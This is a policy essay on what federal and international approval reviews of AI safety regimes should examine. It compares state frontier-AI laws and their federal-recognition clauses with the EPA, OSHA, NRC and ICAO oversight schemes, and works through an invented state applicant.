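# What Federal and International Approval Reviews of AI Safety Regimes Should Cover

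## What it means to approve a safety regime

Governments often let another body supervise on their behalf after deciding that its arrangements are good enough. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets most states issue water pollution permits under federal law. The European Commission lets personal data flow freely to a foreign country once it has found that the country protects privacy adequately. Laws and proposals for artificial intelligence now involve the same kind of decision.

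Approving a safety regime involves three parties. The developer is the AI company that trains and releases models. The applicant, which may be a state, a country or a private organisation, oversees the developer. The approval body is an outside authority that decides whether to accept the applicant's safety regime. A safety regime consists of the laws, institutions, procedures and methods the applicant uses to oversee the safety of developers.

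The scope of review is what the approval body may or must examine before it decides. The body could compare the applicant's rules with a reference standard to establish equivalence, meaning that the rules provide at least as much protection as the standard even though they differ from it. It could examine the applicant's legal authority, such as its powers to demand records, test models and impose penalties, and its institutional capability, meaning the staff, skills, money, equipment and independence it needs to use those powers. It could examine enforcement, which covers finding breaches, having developers correct them and imposing penalties. Or it could examine methodology, meaning the tests, thresholds and reasoning the applicant uses to decide how dangerous a model is.

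Approving a safety regime differs from licensing a company or a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a particular model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. That decision rests on evidence about one model, whereas an approval body uses statutes, budgets, staff lists and old inspection files to predict how an applicant will handle models that nobody has built yet. A mistaken approval also affects more models than a mistaken licence for a single model, because it covers every model the applicant oversees until somebody withdraws it. The applicant can change after the decision too, for instance by losing its only competent testers.

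Some applicants seek approval to gain delegated power. A state with an approved water programme, for example, issues the permits that EPA would otherwise issue. Others seek relief from duplicate rules, so that a company answers to one overseer instead of two. Across borders, applicants usually seek market access, for example for a country's airlines or for firms that process European data.

In AI the decision could arise in four settings:

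- A federal agency could approve a state's programme for overseeing developers.
- A state could recognise federal rules, accepting a developer's compliance with them in place of compliance with its own.
- An international organisation could certify that a country oversees its developers to an agreed standard, as a proposal for an International AI Organization envisages.
- A government could license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI developers or systems against set requirements.

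### Approval schemes outside AI

Other fields have run comparable schemes for decades.

| Scheme | Who approves or assesses whom | For what |
|---|---|---|
| State water permits | EPA approves a state | Issuing pollution discharge permits under the Clean Water Act in EPA's place |
| State air plans | EPA approves a state's plan | Meeting national air quality standards under the Clean Air Act |
| State workplace safety plans | The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) approves a state | Setting and enforcing workplace safety standards in OSHA's place |
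| Nuclear Agreement States | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes an agreement with a state | Licensing and inspecting users of certain radioactive materials, but not power reactors |
| Aviation audits | The International Civil Aviation Organization audits a country; the US Federal Aviation Administration separately rates countries | Overseeing airlines and other aviation activity; a poor US rating stops a country's airlines from adding services to the United States |
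| Anti-money-laundering evaluations | The Financial Action Task Force, or a regional counterpart, evaluates a country | Laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, and their results in practice |
| EU data adequacy | The European Commission approves a non-EU country | Receiving personal data from the EU without extra safeguards |

State air plans illustrate the usual approval sequence. EPA sets national limits for pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. EPA checks the plan against a list of requirements in section 110 of the Clean Air Act. Once EPA approves the plan, both federal and state authorities can enforce it. If a state submits no plan, or doesn't fix an inadequate one, EPA must write a federal plan for that state.

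Two of the schemes do not grant approval in the strict sense. The International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force report their findings, and much of the consequence comes from how others, such as foreign regulators and banks, respond. They still belong in the comparison because their assessors face the same choice about what to examine.

### Federal approval of state AI regimes

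No US statute appears to give a federal agency the job of approving state AI safety regimes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, December 2026) still described states as moving ahead in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. The federal government has focused on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the main attempts over the preceding year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of which is a statute. The executive order does involve a federal judgment on state laws, since it makes states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds, but that judgment is about burden, so a state cannot use it to show that its regime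 protects people well.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, offers no route to approval either. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue over violations of the federal rules, but a state could not keep its own programme in those areas by submitting it for approval. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 among the laws the clause targets.

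On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that changes the clause to "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Her office had not released the full text by the end of that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes.

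A federal floor would require approval decisions without naming anyone to make them. Somebody must decide, for example, whether SB-53 is more protective than the federal act, a question Broadband Breakfast lists as open. If the statute doesn't specify who decides, the job will probably fall to courts, one lawsuit at a time, while developers wait to learn which law binds them. An approval body could decide in advance.

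Legal scholars have proposed arrangements closer to the environmental schemes, under the name of cooperative federalism. *Federalism & Algorithms* (Rubenstein, 2025) describes this as national, state and local governments working on a common problem within a framework that federal law sets. The usual instrument is conditional preemption, in which federal law displaces a state's law unless the state opts into the federal programme, generally by meeting the federal standards or obtaining a waiver. If a state declines, the federal government does the work. States have this choice because the Supreme Court reads the Tenth Amendment as forbidding Congress to order them to carry out federal policy. Congress can, however, offer them money or the chance to keep their own rules.

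*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) proposes conditional preemption for AI, modeled on section 110 of the Clean Air Act. Congress would set minimum requirements, and states could add to them where local conditions or new risks warranted it. The Center for American Progress (2025) cites the same Act as a good example of preemption because it sets a federal baseline and lets states go further.

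Hung argues that AI changes faster than federal rulemaking, so states can respond first and federal agencies can learn from the results. He also expects courts to view preemption more favorably where Congress has built a detailed scheme that gives states a role. Rubenstein stresses that if one level of government fails to enforce the law, perhaps because industry has captured it, the other still might. These arguments differ in strength, but they apply fairly well to frontier AI.

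Another of his arguments, that state enforcers reduce the demand on federal resources, applies less well to AI. EPA needs the states because there are polluters all over the country. Very few companies train frontier models, so a federal office of moderate size could deal with them all directly.

That weakness gives the opposing view some force. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) finds the strongest case for federal regulation in model development, because it is a national industry with large economies of scale and the federal government is building expertise that states would struggle to match. The White House framework goes further. It calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and would bar states from regulating it (quoted in *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, Biometric Update). If that is right,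 there should be no state regime for a federal body to approve.

Yet a need for uniform rules does not settle who should apply them. Fu and Phillips-Robins themselves describe how Congress wrote national food-labelling rules that states can enforce but not change. On vehicle emissions, they describe a compromise in which only California may seek a federal waiver for its own standards, because carmakers found they could accept two standards but no more. Cooperative federalism for AI could borrow from either arrangement. Under the first, an approval body would mainly review states' inspectors rather than their rules.

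Some proposals divide power between the federal and state governments without requiring any approval. In *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), David Beier, a former White House domestic policy adviser, proposes dividing the work by subject. The federal government would predominate in national security and cybersecurity, and the states would keep matters such as the electricity and water use of data centres. If the subjects don't overlap, neither government needs to judge the other's regime.

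Rubenstein thinks a large cooperative programme for AI is unlikely soon, but he considers smaller ones politically feasible. He offers his examples as illustrations, not a finished design. Hung suggests that the federal baseline cover accountability, nondiscrimination and explainability, but does not specify how an agency would judge whether a state had met it.

### An invented applicant: State A

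State A is an invented state whose AI safety law covers six developers. Each developer releases four models a year, so the state's office faces 24 releases annually. The office has 12 staff and a budget of $5 million a year. It can demand documents from developers and fine them up to $1 million per violation. Four of its staff are able to test models, but the law does not give the office the power to test developers' models. The law also requires yearly audits.

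Suppose Congress has passed a conditional preemption statute and State A applies for approval. If the federal approval body grants it, State A continues to oversee its six developers in place of the federal government. If the body refuses, federal rules displace State A's.

A badly chosen scope of review could lead the approval body to approve a regime that does not protect the public. If the scope covers only the text of State A's law, for example, reviewers might confirm that the law provides for fines, a yearly audit and a power to demand documents, but never ask whether anyone in State A could tell that a developer's account of its own model was wrong. Their approval may then leave the public worse off than no review would, because the federal government steps back and other people take the approval as an assurance.

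The opposite error is to reject or rewrite a regime that does protect. Suppose the review covers every test and threshold, and State A's audits work well but use different tests from the approval body's own. The reviewers refuse approval, or withhold it until State A adopts the federal tests. Rewriting is harder to notice than rejection because the regime is eventually approved and everyone appears content. But the states then stop trying anything the federal government has not already thought of, which was much of the reason for involving them, and every state's audits miss the same problems the federal tests miss.

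Whether wrongly refusing a regime does more harm than wrongly approving one depends on what follows a refusal. Where OSHA has not approved a state's plan, federal inspectors cover private workplaces, so most workers are still protected after a wrongful refusal. If Congress displaced unapproved AI regimes without funding a federal office to take over, refusing State A would leave six developers under federal rules that no agency had the staff to enforce.

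## How closely an approved regime must match the standard

A federal body reviewing State A needs a way to compare the state's rules with the federal ones. Existing laws use four tests. They differ in which regimes pass and in how much the reviewer has to read.

An identity test requires the applicant's rules to be the same as the standard's. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) quotes an example from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which forbids states to set any requirement for medical devices that is "different from" the federal one. That clause preempts state rules rather than approving them, but it calls for the same comparison. Stricter rules fail as well as weaker ones, so the reviewer can compare the two texts without judging which is safer. Bullock notes that the clause's breadth is proportionate to a very intricate federal regime. AI has no such regime, and an identity test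 applied to a minimal standard would keep every state from requiring more than that minimum.

A strictness test lets the applicant exceed the standard but not fall below it. The reviewer still compares each of the applicant's rules with its counterpart in the standard, but must also decide which is stricter. This is easy for reporting deadlines but harder for definitions of an incident, because each definition may cover events that the other leaves out.

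Under an equivalence test, a regime's rules may differ from the standard if they give at least the same protection. For example, a state might replace audits with its own inspectors, stationed at each developer. The legal text won't show whether those inspectors find what auditors would have found, so the reviewer needs evidence of how the rules work in practice. The European Commission uses a test of this kind for its data adequacy decisions.

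In a compatibility test, the reviewer checks whether the applicant's regime fits with the others around it. The reviewer looks for contradictory instructions to the same developer, activities that no overseer covers, and incident reports that can't be combined into national figures. Compatibility can't serve as a safety test by itself, because a very protective rule can fail and a weak one can pass if its weakness causes no problems for other jurisdictions.

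| Test | Does a stricter state rule pass? | Does a different method pass? | What the reviewer must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | No | No | The two legal texts |
| At least as strict | Yes | Only if the reviewer can rank the two methods | The two texts, including their definitions |
| Equivalent protection | Yes | Yes, if it protects as well | The texts and evidence of how the rules work |
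| Compatibility | Yes, unless it causes a conflict or gap | Yes, on the same condition | The applicant's rules and those of other jurisdictions |

Developers have an interest in the stricter forms of matching. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urges states to pass laws that "mirror one another" until they amount to a national standard. But he accepts that state laws will not all be identical, and he asks only that they share a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. This is closer to asking for compatible laws than for identical ones.

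Whichever test applies, the reviewer must first check that both sets of rules cover the same companies and dangers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares six US state bills with EU, industry and international frameworks, finds broad agreement on what developers should do, such as publishing a safety framework and assessing risks, but differences in which models and harms count. Current US bills define catastrophe by more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm. Two regimes with the same 72-hour reporting deadline could therefore require reports of very different events.

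### Recognition clauses in three state laws

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois each include a test of whether a federal rule matches the state's own. A state agency reviews the federal rule, which reverses the usual roles. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes the same three steps in each law. The agency designates a federal rule, the developer chooses to follow it, and the state then accepts compliance with that rule in place of compliance with its own, which spares the developer duplicate duties.

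#### Designation

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet two conditions, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text. The federal standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, those required by this section", and the federal document must be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk".

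Because the first condition uses "or", a federal rule can meet it by being either stricter or roughly as good. None of the three laws defines "substantially", so each agency must decide how large a shortfall to tolerate. The second condition requires very little because it concerns the federal document's purpose. A reviewer could settle it by reading a statement of purpose, without assessing whether the document reduces any risk.

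The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same words as California's law and gives the decision to an office in the Department of Financial Services. However, a federal rule would have to match a different deadline in each state. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, and California allows 15 days. If a federal rule set the deadline at seven days, California's agency could designate it as stricter than the state's own, but New York's office could hardly find it substantially equivalent to 72 hours.

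It also matters when the reporting period starts. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident. New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A federal rule that gave developers 72 hours from confirming an incident would look the same as New York's in a summary table, but a developer could spend weeks on confirmation before the 72 hours began.

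#### Election and breach

Designation affects a developer only after the developer declares to the agency that it intends to follow the federal rule. The developer can later withdraw the declaration. While the declaration is in effect, the state treats the developer as compliant only to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Under the Illinois law, failing to meet that standard is itself a violation of the state's Act (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). California and New York have the same provision.

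Because of this third step, a state could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable, although only against developers that chose it. Federal guidance is often not binding, but all three states allow their agencies to designate it. Once a developer elects a designated guidance document, failing to meet it violates state law.

California and New York must revoke a designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions, and Illinois must update the guidance on its website. Each state's agency therefore has to keep monitoring the federal rules after designation.

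#### Coverage

In California and New York, the relief extends only to incident reporting. A developer that chooses to follow a federal reporting rule must still publish its safety framework and transparency reports under state law. New York also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each incident report at the same time as it files the report federally. California's clause has no such requirement, so its agency could stop receiving incident reports directly after it recognises a federal rule.

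Illinois sets a harder test for federal rules because its own law requires more of developers. The law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first of the three to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), a federal rule must require equivalent incident reporting and address catastrophic risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act". It must also require independent audits of developers' risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.

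California's reviewer can ask whether a federal rule aims at catastrophic risk, but the words "in ways that" require a reviewer in Illinois to compare how the federal and state laws reduce that risk. The federal rule must satisfy all of the Illinois conditions, so exceeding one does not excuse failing another.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's role | May designate by regulation | May designate by regulation | Shall designate on its website |
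| State deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What the federal rule must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, ways of addressing risk, audits |
| What the developer is relieved of | The incident-reporting section | The incident-reporting subdivision | The Act, so far as the developer meets the federal rule |
| Copies of federal incident reports to the state | Not required by the clause | Required | Not required by the clause |

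Illinois may excuse developers from more duties than its test covers. The law treats an electing developer as compliant with "this Act", which includes whistleblower protections, but none of the conditions requires the federal rule to protect whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster reads the clause as covering frameworks, audits and incident reports. That reading is more sensible, and the words "to the extent that" give it some support, but a developer could argue for the broader one. A drafter could avoid the dispute by granting relief only from the duties the reviewer has compared.

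#### Whether any state has designated a federal rule

None of the three agencies appears to have designated anything yet. Morrison Foerster treats designation as a future step, and Congress has passed no comprehensive framework for the states to recognise. New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and the Illinois duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later. The Illinois agency "shall" designate a federal rule, while the other two "may", but no such rule exists yet.

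A voluntary federal framework came out of an executive order of June 2026. CSIS describes it as a way for companies to give the government access to their models before release. Unless the framework also sets standards for reporting incidents, it would fail the first condition in all three states.

The FRONTIER Act would be a more plausible candidate because it covers both incident reporting and auditing. As introduced, though, it would displace the state duties, so developers would have none left to replace by choosing to follow the federal rules. The recognition clauses would matter more under Trahan's proposed federal floor, because developers would face both sets of rules and want to know when one set of reports would satisfy both.

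A legislature can also make the comparison itself. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would treat developers as compliant if they agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. No state official would compare the EU's rules with Illinois's. The bill would also stop applying once the federal government adopted "overlapping" requirements, a term that does not require the federal rules to be as strict. This approach saves the state the expense of a review, but if the EU later weakened its rules, Illinois would keep accepting them until the legislature acted.

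### How federal agencies apply such words

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 uses a phrase much like the states'. OSHA approves a state plan only if the state's standards and their enforcement will be "at least as effective in providing safe and healthful employment" as the federal ones on the same issues. A state can copy the federal standard, which leaves little to review, or write its own and justify the differences. When OSHA issues a new standard, states generally have six months to adopt one at least as effective.

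OSHA can often judge whether a state rule is as effective as the federal one by comparing their texts. Federal rules generally require fall protection for people building houses at six feet or more. A 2012 Arizona law generally required conventional protection, such as guardrails, nets or harnesses, only from 15 feet. The texts were enough to show, without injury data, that a roofer working at ten feet had weaker legal protection in Arizona. OSHA rejected Arizona's rule in 2015, and the state went back to the federal one.

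The 1970 Act adds a condition for products that move between states. If a state's standard for such products differs from the federal one, "compelling local conditions" must require it, and it must not unduly burden interstate commerce. This is a compatibility test in a scheme that otherwise allows stricter state rules. The same condition in an AI statute could remove much of the freedom that the main test grants, because a frontier model is sold in every state at once and few of its dangers are local. A duty to report incidents to the state would probably survive, but a rule requiring the model itself to behave differently in that state probably would not.

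Section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to find that a state's programme is both "adequate" to protect public health and safety and "compatible" with the Commission's own. A programme can protect people well enough and still be incompatible. The Commission reports the two findings separately, so the state knows which problem it has.

Compatibility does not mean the same thing for every rule. The Commission sorts its rules into categories:

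- Basic radiation protection standards must be essentially identical in every state. So must rules with large effects across state borders, such as those on transporting radioactive material.
- For a middle group, the state must achieve the essential objectives of the federal rule but can choose its own means, and it can be stricter.
- For most of the remainder, compatibility requires nothing, although states must still meet the objectives of certain rules that matter particularly for health and safety.
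- Some subjects, such as nuclear power reactors, stay with the Commission altogether.

The yearly limit on radiation exposure for members of the public, generally one millisievert, is one of the basic standards. A state that set its limit at half a millisievert would be more protective but would still fail to match the standard. The Commission accepts the loss of that extra protection because the whole country uses dose limits as a common measure.

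An AI approval body could sort its standard in the same way. The definition of a reportable incident belongs with the rules that should be identical, since national figures are unreliable if states count different things. California, New York and Illinois already use the same threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and nearly the same list of incidents. This is partly because New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring some key definitions closer to California's, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports. Audits would fit the middle group, where the state must achieve the purpose but can choose the method.

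### A hard case: faster reports, fewer audits

Suppose State A requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and undergo an audit every year. The federal reference standard allows 15 days for reports but requires an audit every six months. State A is stricter on reporting but laxer on audits.

State A's regime would fail an identity test on both its reporting deadline and its audits. Under a strictness test applied rule by rule, it would pass on the deadline, which is 12 days shorter than the standard's, but fail on audits, because its six developers would undergo six a year in total where the standard requires 12. The approval body would then refuse the application or approve it on condition that the state doubled the number of audits.

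State A's rules are compatible with the standard. A developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours and arranging two audits a year, although this costs more than following either alone.

To reach a whole-regime verdict, reviewers judge whether State A's rules, taken together, protect the public as well as the standard does. Judging by the numbers alone, they probably don't. If problems arise at random times, one that only an audit can catch will last six months on average before the next yearly audit, compared with three months under the standard. Each developer releases four models a year, so four could come out between audits instead of two. The faster reports do nothing to make up for this when a developer misses or hides an incident.

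The numbers may be misleading, however, because "audit" can mean very different things. The yearly audit in Illinois checks whether a developer has complied with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, but the law does not require auditors to test the models. Two such audits might find less than one in which auditors tested all four of a developer's releases. If State A's yearly audit included such testing, or if every incident report triggered an extra audit, its regime might protect people better than the standard, and the rule-by-rule verdict would be wrong.

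The best argument for judging rule by rule is that reports and audits guard against different failures, and nobody knows how many days of faster reporting are worth one missed audit. A reviewer who trades them off has to invent that number, and an applicant under pressure from developers will propose one that suits it. Rule-by-rule verdicts also take little work and are predictable. State A would know before applying that it needed a second audit, and a court could check the reviewer's reasoning.

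Those who favour a whole-regime verdict can reply that the rule-by-rule method only adds requirements. An applicant gets no credit for what it does better and must match the standard wherever the standard is stronger, so every approved state ends up with the federal rules plus its own additions. If State A had put its effort into one very good audit a year, it would have to require two and would probably make each one cheaper. This loses much of the benefit Hung hopes to get from letting states go first. But a whole-regime review needs evidence of what each rule achieves, and there is very little for AI because the oldest of the three state laws dates from September 2025. Without that evidence, the verdict depends largely on the reviewer's impressions.

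Strictness tests can also lead two governments to reject each other's rules. State A's figures are the same as Illinois's. If the reference standard were a federal law, a federal reviewer comparing rule by rule would reject Illinois's regime because its audits are too infrequent, and Illinois could not designate the federal law because its 15-day deadline is too long. Developers would have to meet the stricter requirements of each, even though both governments meant to spare them duplicate rules.

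The most defensible approach lies between the two verdicts, with the reviewer grouping rules by purpose, allowing different means within each group, and not letting strength in one group make up for weakness in another. The Illinois clause already works roughly this way. It sets separate conditions for reporting, risk reduction and audits, and a federal rule can meet each one by being substantially equivalent. Under such a test, State A would pass on reporting, but it would have to show that one of its audits finds at least as much as two audits that meet the standard, and finds it soon enough.

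## Legal authority

State A could copy the federal standard word for word and still be unable to enforce it, because rules for developers do not by themselves give an overseer any powers. By reading the applicant's statutes and regulations, a reviewer can check for seven powers:

- Jurisdiction over the developer: the law must reach the company that trains the model, even if the company has no office in the state and sells to residents over the internet.
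- Access to records and premises: the overseer must be able to obtain internal test results as well as published reports, and to enter the places where the developer keeps them.
- Testing: the overseer, or a contractor working for it, must be able to run its own tests. Some tests need a version of the model that customers never get, such as one without its usual safeguards.
- Orders to stop or correct: the overseer must be able to halt a dangerous release or require a repair before the harm occurs.
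- Penalties: the text should state which breaches carry a penalty, how large it can be, and whether each day of a continuing breach counts separately.
- Protection of secrets: the overseer must be able to keep a model's weights confidential, even if somebody requests them under a public-records law. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who has them can run the model. Secrecy should not entitle a developer to withhold anything from the overseer, however.
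- Updating rules: if a statute fixes a threshold such as 10²⁶ computing operations, only the legislature can change it. The reviewer should find out which definitions the overseer can amend by regulation.

Few people dispute that an approval body should examine an overseer's legal powers. A developer can turn away even skilled staff if no law requires it to let them in. The review takes little work because most of it is reading. It also leaves the applicant free to decide how to use its powers, so a state has less reason to resent it than a federal opinion on its choice of tests.

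Federal reviews of state environmental programmes routinely cover legal authority. To run an air pollution permit programme, a state must give EPA a legal opinion that its laws provide adequate authority, according to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. The eCFR's *Attorney General's statement* sets a similar requirement for hazardous waste programmes. For state programmes on pretreatment, which means cleaning industrial wastewater before it enters public sewers, the eCFR lists legal authority first among the required elements. The Clean Water Act requires EPA to approve a state's permit programme unless the state lacks adequate authority for certain tasks, and the Supreme Court has held that EPA may not add other criteria. People can still disagree about how much authority is adequate. For example, a developer might accept that a state needs penalties but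 dispute their size.

### The file for a water-permit programme

The Clean Water Act provides an example of a thorough review of legal authority. EPA's *NPDES State Program Authorization Information* lists what a state submits when it wants to issue pollution permits under the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES), the federal permit programme: a letter from the governor, a statement from the attorney general, a programme description, an agreement with EPA, and the state's laws and regulations. EPA decides within 30 days whether the file is complete and within 90 days of receiving it whether to approve the programme, unless the state and EPA agree on an extension. The public can comment and attend a hearing.

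In the attorney general's statement, the state's chief lawyer declares that state law gives adequate authority to run the programme and cites the statutes, regulations and court decisions that demonstrate it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *State Program Requirements* (2004), the state must have adopted those laws by the time the attorney general signs, so a bill that has not passed does not count, and the laws must be fully in effect by the time EPA approves the programme. Because the attorney general works for the government that wants the approval, the statement is an advocate's reading of the law, but EPA's own lawyers can use the citations to check it.

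In the programme description, the state explains how it will do the work, including its organisation, permit procedures, system for tracking compliance, the number and occupations of its staff, and its expected costs and funding for the first two years. This covers more than legal authority, although the regulation only requires the state to describe its staff and budget and does not set a size for either.

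The state's agreement with EPA specifies which draft permits the state must send to EPA and lets EPA routinely examine the state's files. EPA can also inspect polluters itself, normally after giving the state at least seven days' notice. Under eCFR's *EPA review of and objections to State permits*, the agreement can give EPA up to 90 days to respond to a proposed permit. EPA can waive its review for some classes of permit, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) lets it end such a waiver for future permits at any time by written notice.

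EPA cannot waive review of discharges that may affect another state's waters. If an AI statute copied that exception, it would cover nearly every release, because a frontier model reaches every state. The federal body could then review each of State A's 24 releases a year, leaving State A with little of the independence that approval was supposed to give it.

Legal review continues after approval. The eCFR requires a state to keep EPA fully informed of proposed changes to its basic legal authority, and a revision may require a new statement from the attorney general. Without this duty, a legislature could get approval for a strong law and then weaken it.

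#### The required inspection powers

The rules on inspection come closest to the problem in State A. eCFR's *Requirements for compliance evaluation programs* requires a state to have procedures to determine compliance "independent of information supplied by regulated persons". Its inspectors must verify the figures that polluters submit and the sampling methods that produced them. A factory could report its laboratory's results honestly and still mislead the state if it sampled only on days when it discharged very little.

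State officers need authority to enter premises, inspect them and copy records. A state still qualifies if its law requires officers to get a search warrant first. Officers must collect evidence in a way that makes it admissible in court. The state must also have the procedures and ability to inspect every major discharger at least once a year.

#### The required enforcement powers

eCFR's *Requirements for enforcement authority* sets minimum powers for dealing with violations. A state must have a way to stop, immediately, any unauthorised activity that endangers public health or the environment, either by its own order or through a court. It must also be able to sue over a threatened violation without first revoking the polluter's permit.

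The regulation also requires state law to set maximum civil penalties of at least $5,000 a day for each violation, maximum criminal fines of at least $10,000 a day for each wilful or negligent violation, and maximum fines of at least $5,000 for each knowingly false statement. The state may not make violations harder to prove than they are for EPA. A state would fail, for example, if it had to prove a polluter's state of mind to win a civil penalty.

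The daily rate matters when a reviewer compares penalties. A penalty of $5,000 a day exceeds State A's limit of $1 million per violation after 200 days. If a developer conceals an incident for a year and State A's law treats that as one violation, the state can collect at most $1 million. With a maximum of $5,000 a day, the lowest that the water rules accept, it could collect about $1.8 million.

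EPA's rules account for states that have these powers but use them poorly. If a state accepts a penalty far below what EPA would have required on similar facts, EPA may sue for penalties itself where the statute permits. Reviewers cannot detect this problem in advance from the attorney general's statement.

### Whether a review of the law is enough

Aviation is a good test because the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, scores countries' laws and their practice separately. ICAO has audited 187 of its 193 member states since its audit programme began in 1999. Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives results up to the end of 2024.

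Auditors work through a set of protocol questions. The 2020 edition, which they used for these results, has 790. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements", the parts that ICAO thinks every oversight system needs. Auditors mark a question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, and a country that cannot produce enough evidence of compliance gets "not satisfactory". The score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is a simple percentage:

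Effective implementation = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

If 40 of the 790 questions do not apply to a country and the auditors mark 600 as satisfactory, the country scores 600 ÷ 750, or 80%. ICAO scores each element as well as the whole system. The world figures below are averages for 159 countries.

| Critical element | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | West and Central Africa, 2024 |
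|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| 2. Specific operating regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| 3. State system and functions | 60.8% | 72.6% | 71.2% |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | 48.5% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% | 65.7% |
| 6. Licensing, certification and approval | 69.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
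| 7. Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | 48.5% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% | 35.7% |

Legislation has the highest world score. The lowest is for the resolution of safety issues, which covers whether a country gets known problems fixed, by enforcement if necessary. About 40% of countries have not implemented procedures for escalating penalties, such as fines and suspensions, against airlines that fail to correct deficiencies in time.

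A review of law alone would have made oversight in West and Central Africa look better than most. The region scores above the world average on legislation but about 21 points below the world average on resolving safety issues. Between 2014 and 2024, its legislation score rose by about 15 points and its score for resolving safety issues by about seven, so the gap between them grew.

ICAO's experts can verify some corrections from headquarters by reviewing documents, mainly corrections to legislation, regulations, policies and procedures. Checking whether inspectors actually carry out inspections usually requires a site visit.

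#### What the scores leave out

Every question counts equally. A question about whether a country publishes its departures from international standards affects the score as much as one about whether it tracks the defects that inspectors find in its airlines, so two countries that each score 80% could have failed on very different things. ICAO has partly addressed this by adding two scores. One covers only priority questions, which have a significant effect on operational safety, and the other covers only elements 6 to 8, where countries put their rules into practice.

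Comparisons between elements also need some caution because each element has its own questions. Some of the gap between the scores for legislation and the resolution of safety issues may exist because it is easier to satisfy an auditor about a statute than about years of follow-up. I doubt this explains all of West and Central Africa's 47-point gap, since the world gap on the same elements is only 21 points.

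The scores measure a country's capability for oversight, not its accidents, which ICAO analyses separately. ICAO reports that fatal accidents have fallen since the audits began, and partly credits the programme, along with better technology and other safety measures. But its analysis compares actual accidents with a projection from accident rates before 1999, so it cannot isolate the effect of the audits or show that a country scoring 80% has fewer crashes than one scoring 60%. Anti-money-laundering evaluators try to assess outcomes more directly by rating a country's results separately from its laws.

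### Evaluation bodies without legal powers

Countries' aviation laws tend to be better than their practice. In AI, by contrast, several governments have set up bodies to evaluate models without giving those bodies any power over developers.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, none of which has a frontier developer by the paper's definition. It records individual provisions in laws, guidance, strategies and bills as of 30 July 2026. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, spread over 16 jurisdictions. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and four of those six require somebody to carry out or undergo an evaluation. Two apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act.

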